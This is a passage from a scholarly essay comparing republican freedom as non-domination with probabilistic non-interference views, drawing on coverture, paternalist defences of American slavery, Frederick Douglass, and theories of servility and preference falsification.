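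Carter and Kramer's own view, however, has the awkward consequence that a slave can have more freedom than a free person. Suppose that Livia's near-saintly master has a walled estate whose guards cut her risk of meeting a robber from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Her average rises to 99.89 per cent, higher than her free neighbour's. Boccacci reports a starker case from Michael Harbour, in which a slave rarely has to work and has plenty of resources to use as she likes, but has no skills and would be destitute if her master released her. Poverty would expose her to constant interference, because other people would keep her off trains and out of houses if she could not pay. On Carter and Kramer's account, she may have more freedom as a slave than she would after emancipation.

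Carter and Kramer can accept this and still want to abolish slavery, because wanting to be nobody's property is different from wanting more freedom of action. Jake Zuehl, whom Pettit quotes, says that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined", meaning that each is wrong for several reasons, any of which would be enough. That makes the slave a poor test case for a definition of freedom. We are so sure that her situation is badly wrong that we may call the whole wrong unfreedom, when part of it is humiliation or the lack of legal rights.

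Boccacci, who also defends freedom as non-interference, argues that a kindly master may preserve or even increase the quantity of his slave's freedom, but lowers its quality. A non-smoker may still value the freedom to smoke because she appreciates that whether she smokes is up to her alone. Nothing is up to Livia alone, so her freedom is worth less even if she has plenty of it. Boccacci thus grants republicans most of what they want without calling Livia unfree. He also concedes that a count of open options, however carefully weighted, misses something that matters about living under a master.

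### Charming the doorkeeper

In a 2011 article on Berlin, Pettit tries to show that anyone who goes as far as Berlin must go all the way to non-domination. His argument begins with Hobbes's contented prisoner, whom Berlin refused to call free because people cannot free themselves by giving up a desire. Moen (2024), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, explains how Pettit extends the point:

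1. You cannot become free by ceasing to want the option that someone has closed.
2. So a choice is free only if every option in it is open whatever you happen to want.
3. Nor can you become free by charming the person who closes the option into opening it.
4. So a choice is free only if every option in it is open whatever that other person happens to want.

Pettit calls the absurd result in the first step "liberation by adaptation" and the one in the third "liberation by ingratiation". He thinks Berlin ruled out liberation by adaptation and had no good reason to allow liberation by ingratiation.

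The argument works well against Berlin's view at its simplest. If freedom depends on how many doors are open, Livia makes herself freer when she opens one by flattering the doorkeeper. The argument works much less well against Carter and Kramer, because flattery is one of the actions they count. In the case of the touchy master, Livia has a 97 per cent chance of seeing her sister if she is charming this morning. But her overall figure stays at 68 per cent, because it still includes what would have happened had she been rude. By being charming, she takes the better of two courses she already had, without gaining a new one. On their account, having to be charming shows that she lacks a freedom her neighbour has.

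Pettit could reply with a case in which charm works permanently. Suppose Livia saves her master's child from drowning, and he resolves never to stand in her way again, whatever she says. If his resolve is as firm as he thinks, her figure rises to almost 99 per cent, and Carter and Kramer must say that she has gained much freedom by pleasing him.

It is not clear that this is absurd. A prisoner who persuades a guard to leave the gate unlocked for good has become freer, because she has changed what would happen if she walked to the gate. A prisoner who stops wanting to go out has changed only her own wishes and is no freer. So someone can accept Pettit's first step and reject his third. Pettit will answer that the guard can still lock the gate. That is true, but counting the guard's power as unfreedom is just the republican view, and Carter and Kramer were looking for a reason to accept that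 view.

### Existing powers and mere possibilities

Kolodny, whose own theory is about inferior standing, accuses republicans of "possibilism". In a 2023 book that Pettit quotes, he describes them as thinking that someone dominates you if his will can encroach on you, no matter how disposed he is to restrain himself. On that view, their only complaint against the kind master is that "there is some counterfactual world in which he doesn't treat you well". Kolodny would rather object to what happens in the actual world.

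He adds that if the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination, nobody can escape it, since strangers could always combine against you. Keith Dowding, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this the coalition problem. For instance, a professor's students could together drive her out of the lecture hall on any day.

Pettit replied in 2026 that "possible" covers two different situations. It is possible *for* Livia's master to interfere with her whenever he likes. It is merely possible *that* a stranger will acquire such power over her or that a crowd will organise, and Pettit thinks people should worry about those risks in proportion to their probability.

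The master's power is a present fact about him, even though we describe it by saying what he could do to the slave. Similarly, a wine glass is fragile while it stands safely in the cupboard, though we describe its fragility by saying what would happen if someone dropped it. This answers the charge that republicans are preoccupied with imaginary worlds. Kolodny himself grants that having power over someone depends on what one can do to her as well as on what one does.

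The reply also covers many of the crowd cases. Students who would each like the professor gone, but have no reason to expect the others to join in, cannot yet act together, so they do not dominate her. Pettit contrasts them with the customers of a café who are all hostile racists. If each knows that the rest would back him up if he told you to get out, the group has power over you before anyone speaks. Lovett calls such a group a latent team. The encyclopedia's example is a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet and can see that the diners and staff would unite to remove him.

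In other cases, it is less clear whether someone can already interfere or might only become able to. Suppose that a creditor may seize Livia if her master misses a loan payment, and that her master is always one bad week away from missing one. Kramer argued in 2008 that whether someone will acquire arbitrary power is always a matter of probability. Pettit's definition covers a power to interfere "at will, or more or less at will", so he could say that the creditor dominates Livia slightly, and more as the payment date approaches. But he would then be conceding part of Kramer's point, because how far the creditor dominates her would depend partly on probability.

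### How many possible worlds protection must cover

Philosophers often state the republican demand in terms of possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have been. Livia can visit her sister in the actual world, but not in a world that differs only in her master's foul temper. Republican freedom requires her to be safe in worlds like that one too. Philosophers call this requirement robustness, and they have to say how many worlds it covers.

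List and Valentini (2016), in *Freedom as independence*, keep the requirement of robustness but drop the requirement that interference be arbitrary. Republicans hold that a law citizens properly control does not make them unfree. List and Valentini think this makes the definition of freedom depend on moral judgement, because one has to decide which constraints are acceptable before one can say who is free. On their account, a person is free to do something only if no constraint that calls for a justification stops her, in the actual world or in a range of nearby ones. Such a constraint counts whether or not a good justification exists, so a fair speed limit reduces freedom as an unfair one does, and whether it is justified is a later question.

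They side with Pettit about Livia. They think it is misleading to call someone genuinely free to act merely because she has appeased her master or caught him in the right mood. A world is nearby if it differs little from ours, and a change in her master's mood is a small difference, however unlikely.

Carter and Shnayderman reply with the example of Mark, who is taking a nap. His wife could stab him with a kitchen knife. She has no wish to, but she would only have to change her mind, just like Livia's master. If a nearby possibility is enough to make Livia unfree, they argue, it also makes Mark unfree to take a nap, or to do anything else that requires being alive. The same goes for anyone who waits on a railway platform or eats in a restaurant. That view would also imply that actual interference removes no further freedom, so Mark would be no less free with the knife at his throat. Requiring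 a lower degree of robustness does not help, because one person's decision would be enough to harm either Mark or Livia.

The obvious difference between the two cases is that the law permits Livia's master to do as he likes but forbids Mark's wife to stab anyone. Carter and Shnayderman object that List and Valentini cannot consistently appeal to this difference, since a physical threat calls for justification as much as a legal one. They add that if legal permission were decisive, many trivial cases would count as unfreedom. The law permits Mark's wife to get to the bathroom before him, and it permits his neighbour to mow the lawn while he is trying to sleep.

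Pettit is better placed to use the legal answer, because he never dropped the requirement that the power be unchecked. Mark's wife would go to prison for stabbing him, so her power over his life is not unchecked, and access to the bathroom is not a basic liberty. Carter and Shnayderman reply that the republican state itself might fall to a coup, after which nobody would be safe. They also find it strange for a theory of freedom to disregard a power to stab someone because the police would respond. The first reply is weak, since a junta that does not exist has no power over anyone. The second is stronger. Punishment would come too late for Mark, and he is protected beforehand largely because the threat of prison makes a stabbing unlikely, so republicans who rely on deterrence are relying at least partly on probability.

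Their theory also does not capture differences in probability well. Carter and Shnayderman discuss List and Valentini's example of the US Patriot Act, the surveillance and detention law that Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001. Joe is a white Christian who works for an insurance company in rural South Dakota. Musa is a devout Muslim from Pakistan who is studying nuclear physics in the United States. If only the possibility of interference matters, the Act reduces their freedom equally. Carter and Shnayderman think it obvious that Musa has lost far more freedom, and they are surely right, even if Joe would be unwise to ignore a power that a later government could use against him.

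Pettit wrote in 2001 that the acceptable degree of dependence on other people's attitudes is a matter of "judgement or stipulation". In 2008 he added a boundary on how far protection should reach, which he called bounded probabilism. People need protection against any use of powers that already exist, but only against the more likely ways in which new powers might arise. His reply to Kolodny makes the same distinction in different words.

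Moen shows that freedom is impossible if it requires safety in every "socially possible world", meaning every combination of what everybody in a society wants. Suppose that only Livia's master and the robber could stop her visit. Each may want to or not, which gives four worlds. If nothing protects her, she gets through only in the world where neither wants to stop her. If a court reliably restrains her master, she gets through in two, and if a police patrol also deals with the robber, she gets through in all four. But the police may want to stop her too. Including their wishes doubles the number of worlds to eight, and in some of those the police stop her. Someone else would then have to restrain the police, and so on without end.

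Each added safeguard, such as the court or the patrol, also protects Livia by interfering with other people. Moen concludes that a theory can require more protection only if it stops counting some of that interference as a loss of freedom. List and Valentini want to count all of it and still have robust protection, which Moen thinks is impossible. He thinks republican freedom may be possible, but that its demand for protection is too vague for a firm verdict.

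Counting the people who would have to turn against someone might make the demand less vague. Livia's master can keep her at home whenever he likes, without anyone else's cooperation. To get away with doing the same to her free neighbour, he would need a constable to ignore it and a magistrate to dismiss the neighbour's complaint.

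## Coverture and the paternalist defence of slavery

Livia and her master are invented, but until well into the nineteenth century English and American law gave every husband much of that master's power over his wife. The American South also had actual slaveholders, many of whom thought themselves kind. Able defenders of both arrangements argued that weak people gain more from the care of someone responsible for them than from an independence they cannot manage.

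### One person in law

Coverture was the common law rule that merged a wife's legal person into her husband's. William Blackstone wrote in *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765–1769) that husband and wife became one person in law, and that the wife did everything under her husband's protection. Her money, furniture and other movable goods became his outright when they married, and so did any wages she earned afterwards. He managed her land and kept the rents while the marriage lasted, though he could not sell it without her agreement. She could not sign a contract in her own name, make a will without his consent, or sue unless he joined the suit. Rich families could keep some property from a son-in-law by putting it in trust, but most brides had no such trust.

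Coverture treated husband and wife as one legal person, and nobody can make a contract with himself, so a husband could not bind himself to his wife by contract. The writer Caroline Norton discovered this in the early 1850s, when her estranged husband stopped paying the allowance he had promised her in a signed deed. He pointed out that the deed was not binding because she was his wife.

Blackstone thought coverture was good for women. He wrote that even a wife's legal disabilities were mostly "intended for her protection and benefit", and he took this as a sign of how much English law favoured women. Wives did get some protection, because a husband had to supply his wife's necessities, and a court that separated a couple could award her alimony from his estate. But he controlled the money that was meant to support her. The law was also less traditional than it looked. According to the National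 Constitution Center, Blackstone picked among existing rules in a way that narrowed wives' legal powers. American treatise writers then copied whole sections of his work, and his version passed from their treatises into state law.

### Good husbands and bad ones

Mary Astell, an English philosopher, made the republican objection to marriage decades before Blackstone wrote. In the 1706 preface to her *Reflections upon Marriage*, she asked how, if all men are born free, all women are born slaves. She described their slavery as subjection to the "inconstant, uncertain, unknown, arbitrary Will of Men", using Locke's phrase for what free subjects escape against his own admirers. Astell was a Tory who believed that subjects should obey kings and wives should obey husbands. She wanted to embarrass the Whigs, who had rejected a king's absolute power but kept their own over their wives. She advised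 women to think very hard before marrying, since they could not appeal against a bad choice.

Mary Wollstonecraft wanted to change the law. In *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792), she argued that a wife needs the protection of civil laws in her own right and must not depend on "her husband's bounty" for her living. She also thought that dependence teaches people cunning. Her unfinished novel *Maria* follows a woman whose husband takes her fortune and her baby and has her locked in a private madhouse. She is unlucky in her husband, but his power to do these things comes from the law.

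In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill answered the argument that good husbands justify the legal power of husbands over wives. He complained that people who defend slavery, absolute monarchy or the rule of husbands always ask us to judge these institutions by their best cases. He granted that there may be great happiness and affection under the absolute government of a good man. But he argued that laws "require to be adapted, not to good men, but to bad". No man has to prove his fitness before he marries, so the law gives drunkards and brutes the same power as considerate husbands.

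This is a strong argument for changing the law, but Carter and Kramer could accept all of it, since it concerns what will happen across a population of husbands. The argument would be much weaker if a state could somehow tell good husbands from bad and license only the good ones.

Mill's own marriage is a better test of the republican claim. Before he married Harriet Taylor in 1851, he wrote a formal protest against the powers the law would give him. He said he had no legal means of giving them up, so he solemnly promised never to use them. He therefore closely resembled the kindly master, though unwillingly. On Pettit's view, Taylor still lived at Mill's mercy, since only his conscience held him to the promise. Mill evidently saw the difference between a promise and a legal constraint, because he wrote that he would have made the promise legally binding if he could.

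### Torvald and Nora

Pettit opens his book *Just Freedom* (2014) with the example of Torvald Helmer, the husband in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* (1879). Torvald, a banker, dotes on his wife, Nora. He gives her pocket money and lets her do nearly anything she likes, though he has forbidden her to eat macaroons. Pettit argues that Nora is still not free, because the law and custom of the time would support Torvald if he chose to stop her from doing anything else.

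Ibsen's plot complicates the example. Years before, Nora secretly borrowed money for a journey that saved Torvald's life. A wife could not borrow without her husband's consent, so she forged her father's signature to get the loan. When Torvald finds out, he calls her a criminal and tells her she may stay in the house but may not bring up the children. A few minutes later the lender returns the incriminating paper, and Torvald forgives her and is as affectionate as ever.

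Carter and Kramer could say that this explains Nora's unfreedom without Pettit's theory. Torvald's kindness always depended on her not embarrassing him, so there were things she could not do and still keep her children. The timing of her exit helps Pettit's case. She leaves after Torvald has forgiven her, when the danger has passed and he is promising to look after her. She tells him that she has been his doll-wife, as she was once her father's doll-child. By then she is objecting to her position in the house, though as much to never having been taken seriously as to his power to interfere.

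### The end of coverture

Legislatures dismantled coverture slowly, and their first reforms were not meant to make wives independent. Mississippi passed one of the earliest married women's property acts in 1839, after a financial panic had ruined many planters. Most of the act concerned slaves. A wife could own them in her own name, so her husband's creditors could not seize them, but he still directed their work and took the proceeds.

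In 1848 New York let wives keep the property they brought to a marriage, and in 1860 it let them keep their earnings and sue in their own names. Parliament let English wives keep their wages in 1870, and the Married Women's Property Act of 1882 let a wife hold and dispose of property as if she were single. In 1891 the Court of Appeal ruled that a husband could not lock up his wife to make her live with him. Husbands kept some other powers for a long time, and English courts did not hold that a husband could be guilty of raping his wife until 1991.

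When the English act of 1882 came into force on 1 January 1883, a woman with a generous husband may have noticed no difference. Her husband had lost the power to take her property, but he had never used it. In Hohfeld's terms, she had exchanged a permission for ownership and an immunity, and she no longer depended on his goodwill to keep her wages. Republicans and their critics dispute whether this made her freer, but her legal position had changed, and her property was now protected if he died in debt or turned against her.

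### The claim that masters cared

Defenders of American slavery admired the older idea of marriage and built on it. The Virginian social theorist George Fitzhugh concluded in *Sociology for the South* (1854) that slavery protects the weak "just as do the relations of parent, guardian and husband". He thought people could feel affection for each other only in a condition of dependence. He wrote that a man loves his wife and children because they are weak, and stops loving his wife when she becomes "masculine or rebellious". Fitzhugh argued that a master never has cause to stop loving his slaves, because they never become his rivals. He also claimed that a slave has nothing to fear from his owner's bankruptcy, since he is "only transferred to another master".

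James Henry Hammond, a former governor of South Carolina with a large plantation, claimed in *Letter to an English Abolitionist* (1845) that slaveholders were generally as kind to their slaves as men are to their wives, children and friends. He denied that a master's power was unaccountable. He argued that the law forbade masters to kill or maim their slaves, that cruel masters lost their neighbours' respect, and that every master knew well-treated slaves produced more. He then quoted official reports on the misery of British workers and told his correspondent that these workers needed emancipating to the level of American slaves.

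Fitzhugh developed this comparison into a theory in *Cannibals All!* (1857). Northerners boasted that free labour was cheaper than slave labour. If so, he reasoned, employers must be leaving their workers less of what they produced than masters left their slaves. He argued that an employer's responsibility ended with the working day, while a master had to feed his slaves in infancy, sickness and old age. He concluded that free workers were "slaves without masters", and that the slaves of the South were the happiest and in some sense the freest people in the world. Hammond drew the same contrast in *The 'Mudsill' Theory*, a speech to the Senate in 1858, telling Northerners that Southern slaves were "hired for life and well compensated".

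Fitzhugh's economic argument is weak. Free labour may be cheaper because free people work better or need less watching, and much of what an owner spent on a slave went to the dealer and the overseer rather than to the slave. But Fitzhugh was right that a worker with no property has to find an employer or starve. American labour republicans said much the same later in the century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their journal on the worker who cannot produce "without giving himself a boss, or master". Unlike Fitzhugh, who thought workers should be enslaved, they wanted workers to own the tools and the land.

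### What protected Lydia

Fitzhugh and Hammond relied on law, self-interest, public opinion and affection to keep masters in check. The North Carolina Supreme Court had already considered how far the law would restrain a master. As Jonathan Murray recounts in *State v. Mann*, John Mann hired an enslaved woman named Lydia from her owner and whipped her for a minor offence. She ran, and he shot and badly wounded her. A jury convicted him of assault, but the court overturned the conviction in 1829.

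Judge Thomas Ruffin's opinion, which the Caselaw Access Project reproduces, could serve as a republican account of slavery. The prosecution had compared a master's authority with that of a parent or a teacher, whose powers the courts limit. Ruffin replied that those powers exist for the child's happiness, while slavery exists for the master's profit and the public safety. Nobody could persuade a slave that it was his duty to work for another man's benefit. Only someone with "no will of his own" would do it, so "the power of the master must be absolute". A slave must understand that he has no appeal from his master. Ruffin called this harsh and said that, as a matter of moral right, everyone must repudiate it. (NCpedia describes him as one of the largest planters in his part of the state.)

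The law did set some limits. In *State v. Reed* (1823), a North Carolina judge had denied that the law put a slave's life at his master's disposal, and Ruffin accepted whatever restrictions the legislature chose to enact. Beyond these limits, he relied on owners' private interest, the affection between people who had grown up together, and the community's hatred of cruelty. Hammond would list the same protections sixteen years later, but the case before Ruffin showed how little they could do. Mann had only hired Lydia, so he had less reason than her owner to keep her fit for future work. A jury of twelve neighbours had convicted him, and the court set their verdict aside.

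Public opinion was selective too. The New York Review of Books reports that Hammond's career stopped for fourteen years under threat of exposure, after he had abused four teenage nieces from a powerful family. He had also bought an eighteen-year-old seamstress, Sally Johnson, and her baby, Louisa. He sexually exploited Sally, and then Louisa from the age of twelve. His wife left him for a time over Louisa, but he still entered the Senate in 1857. In a letter in 1856, he had asked his son not to let any of his children by Sally and Louisa become the slaves of strangers. "Slavery in the family", he wrote, would be "their happiest earthly condition".

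He made an equally damaging admission in his public letter of 1845. Because of the abolitionists, he wrote, owners had taken away some of their slaves' privileges and stopped granting new ones. Owners now had to rely "more and more on the power of fear", and he said that how far this would go depended entirely on the abolitionists. On his own account, then, the slaves lost their privileges because of what white people in Britain and the North had said, and could not have kept them by behaving well.

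### Kind owners

Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in 1838 and became the best-known Black abolitionist, describes a kind mistress in his *Narrative* (1845). As a child he was sent to the Baltimore house of Hugh and Sophia Auld. Sophia had never had a slave under her control before. She did not want him to cringe, and she began teaching him to read. When Hugh found out, he forbade it, saying that reading would make the boy unfit to be a slave. She obeyed, and soon she was stricter than her husband, rushing to snatch newspapers out of Douglass's hands. Douglass blamed the "fatal poison of irresponsible power" and thought slavery had injured her as well as him.

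Douglass agrees here with Price, who said that power intoxicates those who hold it. But one mistress's example cannot show that power always has this effect, and Douglass's story includes another cause. Sophia Auld was a wife, and her husband, Hugh, ended the lessons. The boy's schooling had depended on her kindness, which she could show only as long as Hugh allowed it.

Even an owner whose character never changed could die or run out of money. When the man who legally owned Douglass died, his heirs recalled the boy from Baltimore, valued him alongside the horses and pigs, and divided the slaves among themselves. Douglass was lucky and went back to the Aulds. Solomon Northup, a free New Yorker whom kidnappers sold into slavery, remembered his first Louisiana owner, William Ford, as kind and noble. But in the winter of 1842 Ford needed money and sold him to John Tibeats, whom the historian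 Walter Johnson, quoting Northup, describes as quick-tempered and spiteful. Tibeats soon tried to hang him. An overseer stopped the hanging by pointing out that Ford still held a mortgage on Northup and would lose his money if Northup died.

Fitzhugh's phrase "only transferred to another master" also leaves out the slave's family. No Southern state recognised slaves' marriages, so an owner could sell a husband and keep the wife. *The Weeping Time* tells of Jeffrey, a field hand sold for $1,310 at a huge auction held in Georgia in 1859 to pay his owner's debts. He begged his new owner to buy Dorcas, the woman he loved, and wept when another bidder bought her. The historian Michael Tadman estimated in 1989 that forced sales broke up at least one in five slave marriages in the Upper South.

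### Paternalism in practice

Eugene Genovese, whose *Roll, Jordan, Roll* (1974) is still the starting point for historians of the subject, took slaveholders' paternalism seriously without mistaking it for kindness. He thought that masters needed to see their rule as an exchange of care for obedience. Slaves accepted part of this view, but they treated Sundays off, garden plots and Christmas holidays as care the master owed them, and resisted when he took such things away. But Genovese thought that paternalism also tied each slave to a particular white family and made it harder for slaves to act together.

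If he is right, the slaves had more than bare permissions. Custom gave them something like claims, which they enforced by working slowly or running off for a week. It gave them no immunity, as Hammond's letter confirms, but a master who broke with custom lost work as a result. Pettit's account of a power that its holder can use entirely at will therefore fits many plantations imperfectly.

Genovese's critics doubt that paternalism went as deep as he claimed. James Oakes argued in *The Ruling Race* (1982) that the typical slaveholder owned a few people, moved often and wanted to get rich. Herbert Gutman held that slaves built their families and customs largely for themselves, not in response to their masters. Fitzhugh imagined a master who spent his life nursing his people, but rice planters on the coast of Georgia and the Carolinas lived away from their estates for much of the year, as Jeffrey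 Young notes in *Ideology and Death on a Savannah River Rice Plantation* (1993). Even a master who sincerely believed he had a duty to care for his slaves could treat them terribly. At Gowrie, a rice plantation near Savannah, William Dusinberre found that about nine in ten of the slaves' children died before they were sixteen.

### Republicans and real slaves

All this seems to vindicate the republican view of slavery, yet many republicans kept slaves or said little about those who did. Hammond, who counted himself a republican, called slavery the "corner-stone" of the republic because it kept the poorest half of the Southern population from voting and so made it safe to give every white man the vote. Fitzhugh boasted that in the South "one free citizen does not lord it over another", since slaves did the menial work. Their ideal was non-domination among white men, which they thought depended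 on slavery.

Melvin Rogers, in *Being a Slave of the Community*, thinks the problem lies in republican theory itself, not just in the hypocrisy of those who held it. When American colonists called themselves slaves, they meant that a king had taken away a standing they already had, which better laws could restore. Africans and their descendants in America had no such standing to recover, because most white people thought slavery was their natural condition. Alan Coffee (2020), in *A Radical Revolution in Thought*, adds that free men wrote the entire republican canon, from Cicero to Pettit. If power is arbitrary when nothing forces it to serve the common good, whoever defines the common good also influences which power counts as arbitrary. Freed slaves entered a society where their former masters had already defined it. Laborde likewise calls slavery both the focal point and the blind spot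 of the ideal that Skinner describes.

Rogers also disputes Skinner's and Pettit's claim that the republican idea of freedom had faded from view by the early nineteenth century, which is true only if one leaves out Black abolitionists. David Walker made a republican argument in his *Appeal* of 1829, the year Ruffin decided Lydia's case. He told free Black readers who wanted to know how free they were to try travelling through the South and West. Without their free papers, which white people might take from them, they could be sold into slavery for life.

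### Slaves of the community

Black republicans asked for more than freedom from individual masters and unjust laws, which earlier republicans had seldom needed to do. Douglass told a convention in 1848 that Black Northerners had no individual masters but were "in many respects" the "slaves of the community". Hosea Easton, a minister from Massachusetts, had argued in 1837 that prejudice does deeper injury where no law expresses it, because nobody can repeal it. He described white parents frightening their children to sleep with stories of Black men coming to carry them off. He wrote that it was "nonsense" to stop beating people, leave them in their gore and call it emancipation.

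Martin Delany faced this prejudice at Harvard, which admitted him to its medical school in 1850 with two other Black men. White students resolved that they would not keep company with Black people in the street and could not accept them as fellow students. The faculty gave in, and Delany had to leave the following March.

Republicans can explain part of this, since the white students were what Lovett calls a latent team, and a white stranger who demanded to see a traveller's free papers could usually count on such a team too. Easton's bedtime stories are harder to fit into a theory about power to interfere. Rogers acknowledges that Pettit has a reply. Pettit wrote in 1997 that laws alone cannot keep people free, and that people also need norms of civility, which lead others to respect them without being forced to. Rogers answers that antebellum America had such norms, but that white people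 extended them to one another and did not see Black people as the sort of people who were owed civility.

Rogers seems right on this point, because a norm cannot protect people who do not count in the eyes of those following it. Pettit could add that any decent republic must count everyone, but this is only the goal. He would still need to explain how to change white people's regard in the way Easton and Douglass were demanding.

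Martin Delany and Frederick Douglass disagreed about whether Black Americans would ever win equal standing in the United States. In 1850 Congress passed a new Fugitive Slave Act, which denied people accused of being runaways the jury trials that several Northern states had given them. Delany concluded that a people capable of making and keeping such a law were not people "to whom we are willing to entrust our liberty at discretion". In 1852 he urged Black Americans to emigrate and found a state of their own. Douglass answered that Delany had too little faith in the people of the United States. By the Civil War, Delany had come to think that Black Americans might win equal standing at home. Douglass, however, warned after emancipation that the freed slave was still "a slave to society".

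## Servility, deference and self-censorship

People who live at someone's mercy usually know it, and this changes how they behave. They may guard what they say or flatter the person who could hurt them, and they may come to believe that they matter less than that person does. The word "servility" covers all of this, but a woman who guards her words or flatters a man may privately despise him, whereas one who believes she matters less will defer even when she has nothing to fear.

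Republicans often cite servility, deference and self-censorship in support of their view of freedom. In *To Be Unfree*, Dahl and Nexö (2014) present the argument that a power to interfere makes people unfree not least because it changes what they do. Pettit's ingratiation argument is about whether someone can free herself by charming the man who has power over her. Her caution and charm also raise separate questions about what they reveal of his power and how they affect her.

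### The senators of Tiberius

Much of the republican case about servility comes from the Roman historians Sallust and Tacitus. Skinner (2002), in *A Third Concept of Liberty*, finds in them two ways that people constrain themselves when they know they depend on an absolute ruler. First, they are afraid to say or do certain things. Sallust thought such rulers were more suspicious of good men than of bad ones, so a talented subject did well to hide his talents. Second, they are afraid not to say certain things. Tacitus describes former consuls and praetors jumping up in the Senate, competing to propose the most abject motion. He reports that even the emperor Tiberius, who opposed public liberty, used to mutter in Greek as he left about men so ready to be slaves.

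Some of the flattery was subtle. In the *Annals*, Tacitus tells how Messalla Valerius proposed that everyone renew the oath of loyalty to Tiberius each year. Tiberius asked whether he had put Messalla up to it. Messalla replied that he had spoken of his own accord and would always use his own judgement on public business, even at the risk of giving offence. Tacitus remarks that this was the only kind of flattery left.

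Skinner uses the example of the senators to argue against people who accept that threats reduce freedom but deny that dependence does. A threat works because the victim reviews her options and restrains herself. Someone who knows that she is at a ruler's mercy does the same without being threatened. Anyone who counts the response to a threat as a loss of freedom therefore cannot dismiss the response to dependence as mere self-restraint.

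That seems right, but Skinner also says that the senators acted under no coercion or threat, and that recognising their dependence was enough. One of his examples suggests otherwise. Lucius Piso, a high priest, never volunteered a servile motion and was moderate when he had to make one. Tacitus thought it remarkable that so eminent a man died a natural death. Nobody had to threaten the senators, because they had all seen what happened to others.

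In a footnote, Skinner concedes that people who know that their absolute ruler will never interfere are not under any constraint. Otherwise, he suggests, the pressure on them equals the probability of interference multiplied by the harm it would do. By this formula, a one-in-a-thousand chance of exile exerts as much pressure as a one-in-ten chance of a fine that is a hundredth as bad. The formula explains why a small risk of a terrible punishment can silence people. It also brings Skinner much closer, perhaps closer than he would like, to Carter and Kramer, who think that the probability of interference explains the slave's unfreedom. By Skinner's formula, Livia's near-saintly master would put almost no pressure on her.

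Sallust and Tacitus worried most about the long-term effects of servitude. Tacitus has a German tribe compare conquered people to caged beasts that forget their courage. Sir Thomas Hedley told the House of Commons in 1610 that if the king could take his subjects' goods at will, they would "use little care and industry to get that which they cannot keep". Skinner goes further in an interview with the Stanford Humanities Center, following Tacitus in calling slaves "inevitably slavish".

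It is too strong to say that domination inevitably makes people servile. The comedies of Plautus are full of slaves who outwit their masters. Tacitus, looking back on the silence of Domitian's reign, wrote that Romans would have lost their memory along with their voice "had it been as easy to forget as to keep silence" (translation quoted in Coltman Brown, *Tacitus and A Space for Freedom*).

### Colonel Lloyd's question

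Colonel Edward Lloyd of Maryland owned so many people that he did not know them all by sight, and some of them did not know him. Frederick Douglass tells how Lloyd met a Black man on the road and asked whom he belonged to. The man said Colonel Lloyd. Lloyd asked whether the colonel treated him well, and the man said that the colonel worked him too hard but gave him enough to eat, such as it was. Lloyd rode on. Two or three weeks later, an overseer told the man that he would be sold to a Georgia trader for finding fault with his master. He was handcuffed at once and taken from his family and friends for good.

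Douglass was repeating a story he had heard, but such a story can silence people whether or not it is accurate. Slaveholders also sent spies among their slaves to find out what they thought. The slaves adopted the maxim that "a still tongue makes a wise head". Douglass says that when anyone asked them about their masters, they almost always answered that they were contented and their masters were kind.

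These answers are weak evidence of good treatment, because badly treated people gave them too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 in 100 well-treated slaves tell a visitor they are content, and so do 95 in 100 badly treated ones. If the visitor starts out thinking good and bad treatment equally likely, hearing one man say he is content should raise his estimate of the chance that the man is well treated from 50 to only 51 per cent. A complaint would be much stronger evidence, raising the chance of bad treatment from 50 to 83 per cent, because 5 in 100 badly treated slaves complain and only 1 in 100 well-treated ones do.

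So when Fitzhugh called Southern slaves the happiest people in the world, their own cheerful answers could have been only weak evidence for his claim. The same reasoning would apply to a satisfaction survey in the provider example if customers thought the firm could trace their answers and cut off their service.

The praise was not necessarily all lies. Douglass could not remember telling anyone that his master was unkind, and he did not think this was false, because he measured kindness by the standards of the slaveholders around him. Some slaves also took pride in their masters. When Lloyd's slaves met those of a neighbour, Jacob Jepson, Lloyd's slaves claimed that he was richer and Jepson's that he was the better man, and the argument usually ended in a fight. Among themselves, they cursed the same masters.

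### Behind the master's back

The political scientist James Scott developed a general theory of this double life in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). He calls what subordinates and rulers say in each other's presence the "public transcript", and what subordinates say among themselves the "hidden transcript". One of his examples is Aggy, an enslaved cook in Virginia. Mary Livermore, a white governess in the household, had known her as quiet and deferential. After Aggy's master beat her daughter and left the room, Aggy burst out with a prophecy of the day when white people would be punished for what they had done. Her master had seen only her deference, so he had no way of knowing what she thought of him.

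Scott distinguishes two theories of why oppressed people seem to accept their position. On the "thick" theory, they believe it is just, while on the "thin" theory, they merely think it is unavoidable. He rejects the thick theory except under two conditions. It may hold where subordinates can expect to hold power over others one day, as young men do in a society ruled by elders. It may also hold where rulers isolate people from one another and watch them so closely that they have nowhere to speak freely. This second condition has been rare in history, because slaves could speak freely in their cabins and peasants could do so in taverns. A firm whose AI could listen in every home might come closer to meeting it than any slaveholder did.

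Douglass's account does not fit Scott's theory perfectly. Slaves fought over whose master was greater when the masters were elsewhere, so they were not performing for them. Even those who also cursed their masters had internalized some deference toward them.

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran studies preference falsification, his term for expressing, under social pressure, a preference one does not have. This goes beyond self-censorship, which may involve only keeping quiet. In a 1991 article, he used a simple model to explain why the revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone.

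In a hypothetical group of ten people, each will openly oppose the government once enough others do. One will protest alone, two will join when opposition reaches 20 per cent, and the others will join at 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent respectively. When the first person protests, opposition is only 10 per cent, so nobody follows. But if a bad encounter with an official lowers one person's threshold from 20 to 10 per cent, she joins too. That raises opposition to 20 per cent, which brings in the next person, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting.

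Private opinion has hardly changed, but a government that seemed secure has collapsed. In the model, people misled one another as well as their rulers. When pollsters asked East Germans in early 1990 whether they had expected such a peaceful revolution, about three quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise.

Kuran also argues that preference falsification eventually changes what people privately believe, because people stop thinking of objections that nobody voices. If he is right, one generation's guarded speech can lead the next to defer sincerely.

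### Measuring what people keep to themselves

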